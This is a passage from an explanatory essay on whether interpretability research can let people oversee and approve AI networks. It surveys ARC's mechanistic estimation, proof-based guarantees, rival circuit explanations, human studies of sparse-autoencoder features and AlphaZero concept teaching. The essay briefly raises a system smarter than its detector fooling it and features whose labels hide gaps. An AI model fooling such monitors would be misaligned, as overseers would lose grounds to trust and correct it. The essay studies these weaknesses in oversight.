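The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. It thinks 40 is plausible here, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal to get such a low error rate.

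That argument rests partly on what is plausible, because ARC did not measure the optimisation separately. The count also depends on what else we think the network could have been. In the circuit example, noticing an OR gate adds 1 bit only if we assume that the designer was choosing between OR and AND. Still, surprise accounting penalises an explanation for every convenient detail it includes, which helps an overseer judge whether a neat story about a network is any good.

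### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four hidden units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking every linear piece would no longer count as an adequate explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates roughly match those from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, but is less sure of this than for the smaller network. It also used the analysis to hand-build a version that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

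The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC gave up on checking them and looked for features instead. ARC decoded five of the hidden units, which it calls neurons. The table shows the values these five would hold after the network has read 3, 7 and 5, if the approximations were exact.

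| Neuron | What it approximately holds | Value after 3, 7, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 7 |
| 4 | How far the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 2 |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number just before the latest | 0 |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number two before the latest | 2 |

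(Where every number is negative, the maximum counts as 0.)

Neurons 2 and 4 together track the running maximum. At each step, neuron 2 adds its own value, the old maximum, to neuron 4's value, the latest rise. Neuron 4 subtracts the same sum from the new number, and ReLU turns the result into 0 unless the new number is larger than the sum. Neurons 6 and 1 hold what ARC calls leave-one-out maxima. In the example, ignoring the 7 lowers the maximum and ignoring the 3 doesn't, so 7 is the largest number.

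This looks like the start of a good explanation, but ARC doesn't count it as complete, because it does not lead to a good estimate of the trained network's 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99 per cent accurate, but it needs 22 hidden units. The trained network has only 16, so it must be doing something else at least part of the time. Most of its other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own design. The approximations also get worse as the neurons get more complicated.

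ARC set this estimate as a public challenge, and volunteers have taken the analysis further. One found a formula that closely fits what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden layer, using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest arrived. Another found that setting every input except the two largest to zero makes the network perfectly accurate, and that disabling almost any neuron makes the network much worse. The volunteers found most of these patterns by running the network, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce them from the weights. In June 2026 ARC still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

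Some small networks are easy enough for software to analyse without a person. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automatically turned recurrent networks into finite state machines (sets of states with rules for moving between them) and then into Python code. This worked on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not solve when it wrote programs for them. GPT-4 solved 30 of the 62.

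### Proofs that use what people understood

An overseer might prefer a guarantee of a network's performance to an estimate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove that it works. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

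All 151 networks work in much the same way. Each has an attention head, a component that assigns a weight to each number in the list. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by 1, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight, and the head copies it to the output.

The simplest proof of accuracy tries all 64⁴ possible lists, or about 17 million. A shorter one uses the structure of the network to show that if it is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists built from them. The shortest proofs also rely on how the attention head ranks numbers. In total the team wrote 102 proof strategies, of which these are typical:

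| What the proof uses | Operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it tries every list | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| The ranking and copying mechanism as well | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Proofs based on more understanding of the network were shorter, but their guarantees were weaker, partly because that understanding was slightly wrong. The head's ranking of numbers is almost, but not exactly, a single pattern, and a proof that treats it as one has to allow for the difference. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the pattern more closely. An inaccurate account of the network leads to a weaker guarantee, so overseers can use the guarantee to measure how faithful the account is.

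The larger problem is that a proof must cover the worst case for anything left unexplained. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each approximation had only a small error. But they didn't know how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst combination, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in real networks.

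ARC concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. It prefers to assume that there is no hidden structure until somebody points some out. Mathematicians reason like this when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. An analysis of the same kind of transformer using this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But such an estimate can be wrong if the network contains structure that nobody noticed, which is a serious disadvantage for an overseer worried about hidden faults.

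### Several explanations of the same network

Even if an explanation passes every test, a different one might too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

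There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is on, but not both. Another is to check whether the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first. Only the first method needs a step that detects "both on". If a reviewer is asked to approve a hidden unit because it detects "both on", it matters which method the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual ways of finding out:

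- They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They tested every part of the network that could run by itself, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates. On average there were about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 altogether.
- They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. To test a match, they changed the activations that supposedly held an intermediate result and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

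The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These totals overstate the disagreement, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there is little to distinguish one explanation from another. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Networks that perform more tasks may therefore allow fewer rival explanations. But the two XOR algorithms are different, and the standard tests accepted both.

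Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic response that if an explanation lets people predict and control the network, it may not matter that another would do equally well. This is reasonable when the overseer only cares about cases like those already tested. It is less reassuring when the overseer wants to know what the network will do in new situations, because two explanations that agreed on every test could lead to different predictions there. In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

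A more recent response is that people may be looking for a unique explanation at the wrong level of detail. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. They recommend checking which parts of an explanation still hold after such changes. This could resolve many disagreements about which neuron does what, but it wouldn't obviously resolve the XOR case, where the rival explanations are different algorithms.

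A related problem is that two networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. The best-known example is modular addition, or arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. One learned method, called the Clock, treats the numbers as angles and adds them. Another, the Pizza, uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on the clock. The Pizza method works badly when the numbers are nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint is close to the centre and has no clear direction.

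According to a research summary from IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, networks switched sharply from the Clock to the Pizza as researchers varied their width and the strength of their attention. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel and combined their outputs, and others used methods that did not involve circles at all. The 151 transformers that find the largest number all learned the same method, so methods don't vary this way on every task. But an overseer who has approved one network can't assume that a retrained version works the same way.

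### Approval without human understanding

ARC's tests do not require an explanation to be unique or readable by a person. ARC expects the structure of most networks to be far too complex for people to understand fully. It wants explanations written in a formal language, though these might be as long and unreadable as the network itself. It also wants an algorithm that uses them to estimate whatever the overseer wants to know, and the overseer would see only the estimate.

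This could be most useful for rare disasters. Suppose a detector labels an AI system's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but with the explanation, about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

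ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that allows a mechanistic estimate to do at least as well as sampling with the same computation. The explanation must work for a range of randomly chosen questions about the network. Otherwise the conjecture would be trivially true, because the explanation could simply state the answer. In a more practical version, an algorithm builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training does.

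So far the best results are for networks with random weights, before any training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe a method that estimates a network's average output without running it. Starting from the distribution of inputs, the method calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together and how far they depart from a normal distribution. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities a hundred times too small for that many samples to detect, with an error of less than 30 per cent.

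Training breaks the method's assumption that activations are close to normally distributed. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular departures from a normal distribution much more important. The method also does worse in deeper networks. ARC has since started a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates on random networks with eight hidden layers. It encourages contestants to use language models, which it says are rapidly getting better at making progress on such problems.

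If ARC succeeds with trained networks, an overseer could approve a system without understanding its representations. The overseer would still have to decide what counts as a catastrophe and which situations to consider, and would need a detector that the system can't fool. ARC acknowledges that a system smarter than its detector might fool it, which is much the same problem as the diamond in the vault. The estimates would also be hard to check where they matter most. Wu and colleagues compared theirs with about 17 billion samples, but nobody can check a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ that way. People would have to trust the method because it had worked on more common events.

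Training could also use the estimates directly. Because the estimates in Wu and colleagues' method change smoothly with the weights, training can adjust the weights to lower the estimated risk of a dangerous event, even if the event never occurs in training. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version that trained a small network to imitate a larger random one. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. A harder test would be to check whether the estimates stay accurate once a network is trained to lower them.

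*Returning to ARC*, published when Christiano came back to lead the organisation in 2026, describes a plan that depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he puts this at less than even odds. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

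### What tiny networks say about large ones

According to ARC, anyone who hopes to understand a large language model completely should first be able to understand networks with a few hundred parameters. Language models can also find the second-largest number in a list, so a complete account of one would have to explain how it does this. This is a strong argument against expecting people to understand large models completely any time soon.

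ARC's failure to decode 11 neurons is weaker evidence about partial understanding. A tiny network has to fit its whole computation into a few units, so each unit may do several jobs. A larger network has more room to keep those jobs separate, which fits Olah's experience with image networks. Parts of a large model could therefore be easier to read than those 11 neurons.

In another way, though, tiny networks make the job look easier than it is. Everyone who studied the 432-parameter network knew exactly what it was supposed to compute, so they could recognise a running maximum as a sensible thing for it to store. Nobody has a specification that precise for most of what a language model does, so a reviewer who decoded a neuron might still not know whether the model ought to have it.

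## Experiments in which people read single features

People who study large networks usually examine one feature at a time, because nobody can yet write out a large network's computation as ARC did for a network with ten weights. They look at inputs that strongly activate the feature and try to work out what those inputs have in common. Several research groups have tested how well people do this, mostly by checking whether they can predict the feature's response to new inputs.

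### Choosing between two images

Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) introduced a two-choice test for image networks. Participants see one set of photographs that strongly activate a unit and another set that barely activate it. They then see two new photographs and pick the one that strongly activates the unit. Someone who guesses will be right 50 per cent of the time. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used the test on 80 units from each of nine networks and concluded that more capable networks are not necessarily easier to interpret. Participants were right 83 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32.

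However, participants can pass the test by elimination. Suppose the photographs that barely activate the unit all show corn. If one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other is probably the right answer, and a participant can pick it without knowing what the unit responds to.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They repeated the test for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

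Elimination could therefore account for 10 of the 33 percentage points by which people beat chance on ResNet-50, but fewer than 4 of the 30 points on ViT-B/32. Measured from these new baselines, ViT-B/32 is the easier network to interpret. Most of the advantage over chance remains for both networks, so people did learn something from the examples. But the raw percentage overstates how much they learned, by an amount that varies between networks.

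### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that don't involve choosing between images. Participants saw an artificial image and nine photographs that each strongly activate a feature, along with a heatmap of each photograph showing where the feature is active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

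The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six image networks. Two of the networks had learned from photographs labelled with categories. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad collections of images and then reuse for many tasks. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

A click scored 50 if it landed where the feature's activation was average for that photograph, and 100 if it landed where the activation was strongest. A language network measured how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed, with 1 meaning identical.

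| Network | What it learned from | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |

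People could often tell where a feature would fire, but the click scores may overstate how well they could do this. Someone who ignored the examples and clicked on the most prominent object might also score above 50, and the scoring formula does not correct for this. The heatmaps are only estimates of where a feature fires. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps made by another method, every network's score fell by between 6 and 14 points. ViT-B still came first, but ViT-S dropped below DINOv3 and CLIP.

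The confidence ratings matter most for an overseer, because people were most confident about DINOv2 even though it had the lowest click score and their descriptions of its features agreed least. If overseers approved whatever they felt they understood, they would favour DINOv2 over networks whose features they read more accurately.

Colin and colleagues found no sign of the trend Olah had expected, in which networks become easier to interpret as they grow more capable. All four foundation models scored lower on interpretability than ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, and a network's accuracy at classifying photographs did not predict how well people read its features. Six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. One explanation they suggest is that foundation models already use features that work well but make little sense to people. Olah expected such features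 only once networks passed roughly human performance.

How widely a feature fires was a much better predictor of readability. People found features that fire in a small, well-defined area easier to read than features that fire across a scene. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 on clicks. This suggests that developers could train networks to have more readable features, though nobody has isolated how much capability the networks would lose.

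Both tasks test whether people understand what a feature represents. Colin and colleagues selected features that mattered to a classifier's answers, but participants did not have to say how the classifier used them. They could mark where a feature fires on a dog's ear without knowing whether the network uses it to identify the breed or to find the edge of the head.

### Naming a feature and predicting it

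Even for content, naming a feature is easier than predicting its activation. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, showed 21 people two features from a network that processes photographs of birds, one that fires on tree branches and one that fires on water. For each feature, participants saw five photographs, each divided into 16 squares, with the activation in each square marked as low, medium or high. They wrote what the feature seemed to respond to, then predicted the activation in every square of ten new photographs.

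Chiaburu and colleagues excluded people whose explanations were missing or very vague, leaving 16. Most of them correctly named branches and water, though one thought the branch feature might have to do with the bird's habitat or size. The participants' predictions correlated only moderately with the real activations, averaging 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than guessing. A person can know that a feature responds to water without knowing whether calm water activates it as strongly as ripples.

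Two features can't represent a whole dictionary, especially since the researchers picked them from among the most strongly activating ones. But the study does give an idea of the time involved, since participants took an average of 25 minutes for both features, or about 12.5 minutes per feature.

A person might also understand a feature without being able to name it, so *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a test that needs no written explanations. The test presents five short texts with certain words highlighted. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth does not activate it at all. The task is to find this intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

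Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent of the time when the other four texts were among those that most strongly activated the feature. They scored over 80 per cent on a third of the features and under 30 per cent on one in seven. People who hadn't designed the test would probably do worse.

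They also gave a language model a harder version in which all five texts activated the feature. When four texts activated it very strongly and one only weakly, the model picked out the weak one 51 per cent of the time. So for many features, the texts that activate the feature weakly differ from those that activate it strongly. Someone who studies only the strongest examples, as people usually do, may form too narrow an idea of what the feature responds to.

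The intruder test can't show exactly what the four matching texts have in common. If the highlighted word in all four is "coffee", a reader can spot the intruder without knowing whether the feature responds to the drink, the word or its first few letters.

### Labels that fit the examples but not the feature

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a feature with this problem in Llama 3.1, a public language model. They used a public collection of sparse autoencoder features, which another language model had labelled. One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", mostly matched its label. It fired on "coffee", "espresso" and coffee-related words in German and Japanese, though it missed a few terms such as "portafilter". A feature from a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff" and so also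 fired on "coffin".

These two labels mean the same thing, so an overseer who read only the labels would have no reason to treat the features differently. Ronge and colleagues then suppressed the second feature while the model completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally wrote "coffin", but now it used other words such as "casket". An overseer who suppressed the feature to stop a model from discussing coffee would therefore also change what it writes about funerals.

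Labels that sound more careful can have the same problem. A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on the exposure of a photograph. Ronge and colleagues looked for problems in a small number of features, so we can't tell from their examples how common such errors are.

Suppressing a feature tests how the network uses it, by showing how the output changes when the rest of the network receives less of that feature. The two-choice, clicking and intruder tests don't measure this. But a suppression test covers only the sentences that somebody tries, so the coffee feature would have passed if the researchers had tried only sentences about drinks.

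A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that its label covers. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such features in a dictionary of about a million features from Gemma 2, a Google language model. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 texts that activate the feature and asked it to write ten new ones of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

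Most of the 1,347 features that an automatic test rated as highly interpretable fired on more than half of the new texts, but 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Language models wrote the new texts, which might have been unsuitable, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare some of them with the originals, without saying which were which. The raters considered 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that had activated it, so the failures were mostly not due to unsuitable texts.

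About 6 per cent of the highly interpretable features fired on half of the texts or fewer, but the rate for the whole dictionary is unknown. Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of their initial 10,000 features, because the others were too rare or often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

One cause is that sparse autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time. If the dictionary has features for both mathematics and algebra, the autoencoder may learn to use only the algebra feature on a text about algebra. The mathematics feature is then inactive on that text, although its label covers algebra. David Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

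These gaps could be serious for an overseer. Suppose a company approves a model for release partly because a "harmful request" feature warns of misuse. If the feature fires on only half of harmful requests, its strongest examples will still all be harmful requests, so the label will look right. Studying those examples more closely won't reveal the gap, because they don't include the texts the feature misses. Someone has to collect harmful requests independently and check whether the feature fires on them.

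Tian and colleagues compared dictionaries of 65,000 to about a million features and found that larger ones had lower average sensitivity. An overseer who wants to cover more of what a model represents needs more features, but each feature is then, on average, a less reliable guide to the concept in its label.

### How long a full review would take

According to Ronge and colleagues, the largest dictionary that Anthropic extracted from its Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024 had about 34 million features. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 2.8 million hours to review them all, or about 1,400 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

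Five minutes is an assumption. Participants in the study by Colin and colleagues each gave about 35 responses in a session of 10 to 13 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds per response. Participants in the study by Chiaburu and colleagues needed 12.5 minutes per feature. The collection that Ronge and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 has about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, or roughly a million in total.

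| Time per feature | One million features | 34 million features |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 3 working years | 94 working years |
| 5 minutes | 42 working years | 1,400 working years |
| 12.5 minutes | 104 working years | 3,500 working years |

Colin and colleagues paid participants about $16 an hour. At that rate, having people spend five minutes on each of 34 million features would cost about $45 million, which a leading AI company could afford. 1,400 reviewers would need a year to finish.

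That much work would be harder to justify because the review would cover only some of the model's features. The 34 million features came from a single layer in the middle of the model. Anthropic believed that a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger, and even a set ten times larger would take 14,000 working years to review. The review might also not apply to a new dictionary of features from the same network. Colin and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on each of their six networks, changing only the random starting point. Between 16 and 50 per cent of the features in the first dictionary had no close match in the second.

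Reviewing features one at a time would also miss how they work together. A feature for chemistry and a feature for a user's anger may each be harmless, but a circuit that responds to both together might not be. Nobody could review every pair, because 34 million features form about 580 trillion pairs.

Overseers could avoid most of this work by reviewing only the features that are active in a case they care about, or by asking people only to identify features that are irrelevant to a task, which developers can then delete. A concept bottleneck model reduces the work further, because its designers choose a short list of named concepts before training. None of these methods gives an overseer grounds to approve everything a large network represents.

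In practice, language models write most of the labels. The evidence that they can replace people is strongest for judging whether a feature's examples belong together. When Paulo and Belrose gave the intruder test to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its scores for the 56 features correlated with their own at 0.85. The model usually scored a little lower than they did, so it was probably not relying on patterns that people can't see. Chiaburu and colleagues found that a language model made more accurate predictions than the average participant for the branch feature (0.66 against 0.51) and the water feature (0.88 against 0.63). It did so even though it was given written captions of the squares instead of the photographs.

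But a model that labels a feature from the same examples as a person will miss the same things, such as a feature for coffee that also fires on coffins, unless coffins appear in the examples. When Tian and colleagues added automatic labels to the instructions for writing new texts, the texts became less likely to activate the feature. They thought this was because some of the labels were too general. Model-written labels are good enough for finding features to study further and for setting aside ones that make no sense. Before an overseer relies on a feature, someone still has to test it on inputs chosen to prove its label wrong.

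### Teaching grandmasters a concept from AlphaZero

All the tests so far work best when a feature stands for something people already know, like branches or coffee. Concepts that nobody has yet are harder, as in Byrnes's example of an AI inventing nanotechnology. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such concepts from a chess program and teach them to some of the world's best players.

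AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that explain why AlphaZero prefers one continuation to another. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in one layer's activations, and wrote that direction as a list of numbers, v.

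To find v, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with others that it considered and rejected. After each move, they multiplied each activation by the matching number in v and added up the results. They required this sum to be at least as high for the chosen continuation as for the rejected ones. If z⁺ stands for the activations in the chosen continuation and z⁻ for those in a rejected one, the condition is:

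v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Suppose a layer held only three numbers, with z⁺ = (3, 1, 4) and z⁻ = (1, 2, 6). Then v = (1, 0, 0) meets the condition, because 3 is more than 1, but (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) do not. Many lists can meet a single condition, so the researchers used several rejected continuations, starting from different points in the chosen one. Among the lists that met all the conditions, they looked for one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which tends to make most of them zero. The search also has to exclude a list of all zeros, which would pass trivially. The researchers reversed the condition for concepts that AlphaZero chose moves to avoid, such as the loss of a piece.

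The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the method on concepts that people already had. The conditions held in 99 per cent of new cases for the presence of a particular piece, and in 92 per cent for standard strategic themes. When the researchers pushed the network's activations in the direction of a known theme, AlphaZero found the right move more often in puzzles on that theme. This suggests that the network uses these directions when it chooses moves.

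Most candidates for new concepts were not worth teaching. To get complicated ones, the researchers took positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself. They then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version about positions involving the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. If the concept was useful, this student would improve on other positions involving it, and by more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
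- **Novelty.** They collected the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and on positions from games between people. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct v more accurately from the activations on AlphaZero's games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those that were left.

About 17 of every thousand candidates passed both filters. The novelty filter measures novelty only indirectly, since a concept can be rare in recorded games but familiar to a strong player.

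The students were four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each chose moves in puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. No one described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

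| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The study keeps the scores anonymous, so the rows do not follow the order of the names. Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

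### What the grandmasters learned

In one of the puzzles, White can develop a bishop to e3, a natural move and the one the grandmaster chose. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The apparently wasted move draws Black's pawn to h6, where it leaves the king more exposed. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

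After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained that the pawn on h6 would help White open lines later. This player had solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and solved two of four new ones afterwards. The player could explain why the move was good, so the lesson conveyed the reasoning behind it, at least for that particular position.

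Even so, a player can choose the correct move without understanding the plan behind it. In a puzzle on another concept, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move before any teaching but missed a queen move that was part of the plan. The same player failed to find AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on that concept. The scores can also understate what players learned, because some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

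The improvement is also less certain than Schut and colleagues suggest. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and rose by 11 puzzles in total, the gains must have varied enough to make the standard error at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice 0.3, so chance alone does not explain the improvement very well.

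A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random, but with only four puzzles per concept in each round, the last ones could well have been easier by chance. They acknowledge that the lesson may also have prompted players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. They had tested for this with the AI students by training some on random positions. They could have done something similar with people by showing other grandmasters the same amount of AlphaZero's analysis on unrelated positions. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

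If the effect is real, it supports the idea that people can learn concepts from machines. But the grandmasters learned from continuations on a chessboard and never saw the activations or v, which the researchers used to group the puzzles. Even the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for a concept had in common. They described one concept as exploiting weaknesses while improving the placement of the pieces, and warned that this description might be incomplete.

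The kind of overseer Christiano imagined would also have to judge whether it is good for the network to compute v. A grandmaster who now plays AlphaZero's moves more often still can't do that. The players were also among the strongest in the world, in a game people have studied for centuries, and they could calculate many of the consequences themselves. A supervisor learning an unfamiliar concept in nanotechnology would have much less to rely on.

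### Whether new concepts need new words

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to convey AlphaZero's concepts instead of describing them. They point out that any description in ordinary language will make a concept resemble ones people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. Been Kim, who worked on the study, co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos. They argue more generally that people and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words often fit a machine's concepts badly. They therefore recommend coining words for the machine concepts people need to learn and for the human concepts people want to teach machines.

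Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model a new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. People already had both concepts, so the demonstration shows that a model can learn a new word from people, which is easier than people learning a new concept from a model.

The AlphaZero study suggests that people can make some progress in understanding a concept without a word for it. A word would still help the grandmasters discuss the concept and notice when they disagreed about it. But a new word could also mislead people, as the label "references to coffee" does. Players might use it confidently while each meant something slightly different, or while all of them missed positions that the network treats as examples.

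Researchers could test this by teaching several grandmasters the word from one set of positions, then asking them to pick out more examples from a mix of new positions. If their choices matched each other's but not the network's, the grandmasters would have invented their own concept instead of learning the network's.

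## Experiments in which people work with models built from named concepts

When people name a feature after training, the name can be wrong, as it was for the coffee feature that also fired on coffins. In a concept bottleneck model, people name the concepts before training. Of the working systems, this model comes closest to a representation that a person can inspect and overrule.

### Correcting a concept

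Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network, g, turns an input x into a list of concept scores, c = g(x). A second network, f, usually much smaller, computes the answer from the scores alone, y = f(c). In one of their tasks, x is an x-ray of a knee, the concepts are signs such as bone spurs, and y is the severity of the patient's arthritis.

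Suppose a model distinguishes two species of sparrow, Savannah and Le Conte's, using three concepts. Each score runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). To get the answer, f multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 1.5. A positive total means Savannah. The numbers here are invented:

| Concept | Weight in f | Score from g | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
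| White throat | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total, after subtracting 1.5 | | −1.1 | 2.1 |
| Probability of Savannah | | 25% | 89% |

The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, but g scores the stripes too low, so the model predicts Le Conte's sparrow. A person who can see the stripes changes that score to 1, and f recalculates the answer. The person doesn't need to know how g detects stripes.

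In principle, this covers content, use and rationale. The concept's name gives the content of a score, the weight shows how f uses it, and a birdwatcher knows why stripes are evidence for a Savannah sparrow. People also shape the representation during training by labelling the concepts in the examples g learns from. But they decide in advance what the network should represent, whereas Christiano wanted them to judge representations that the network had learned on its own.

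Koh and colleagues found that models built from named concepts were about as accurate as ordinary end-to-end networks on knee x-rays and photographs of birds. Replacing wrong concept scores with the true values improved the models' answers. But a program made those replacements using the correct labels, so the experiment didn't show whether people could do the same.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

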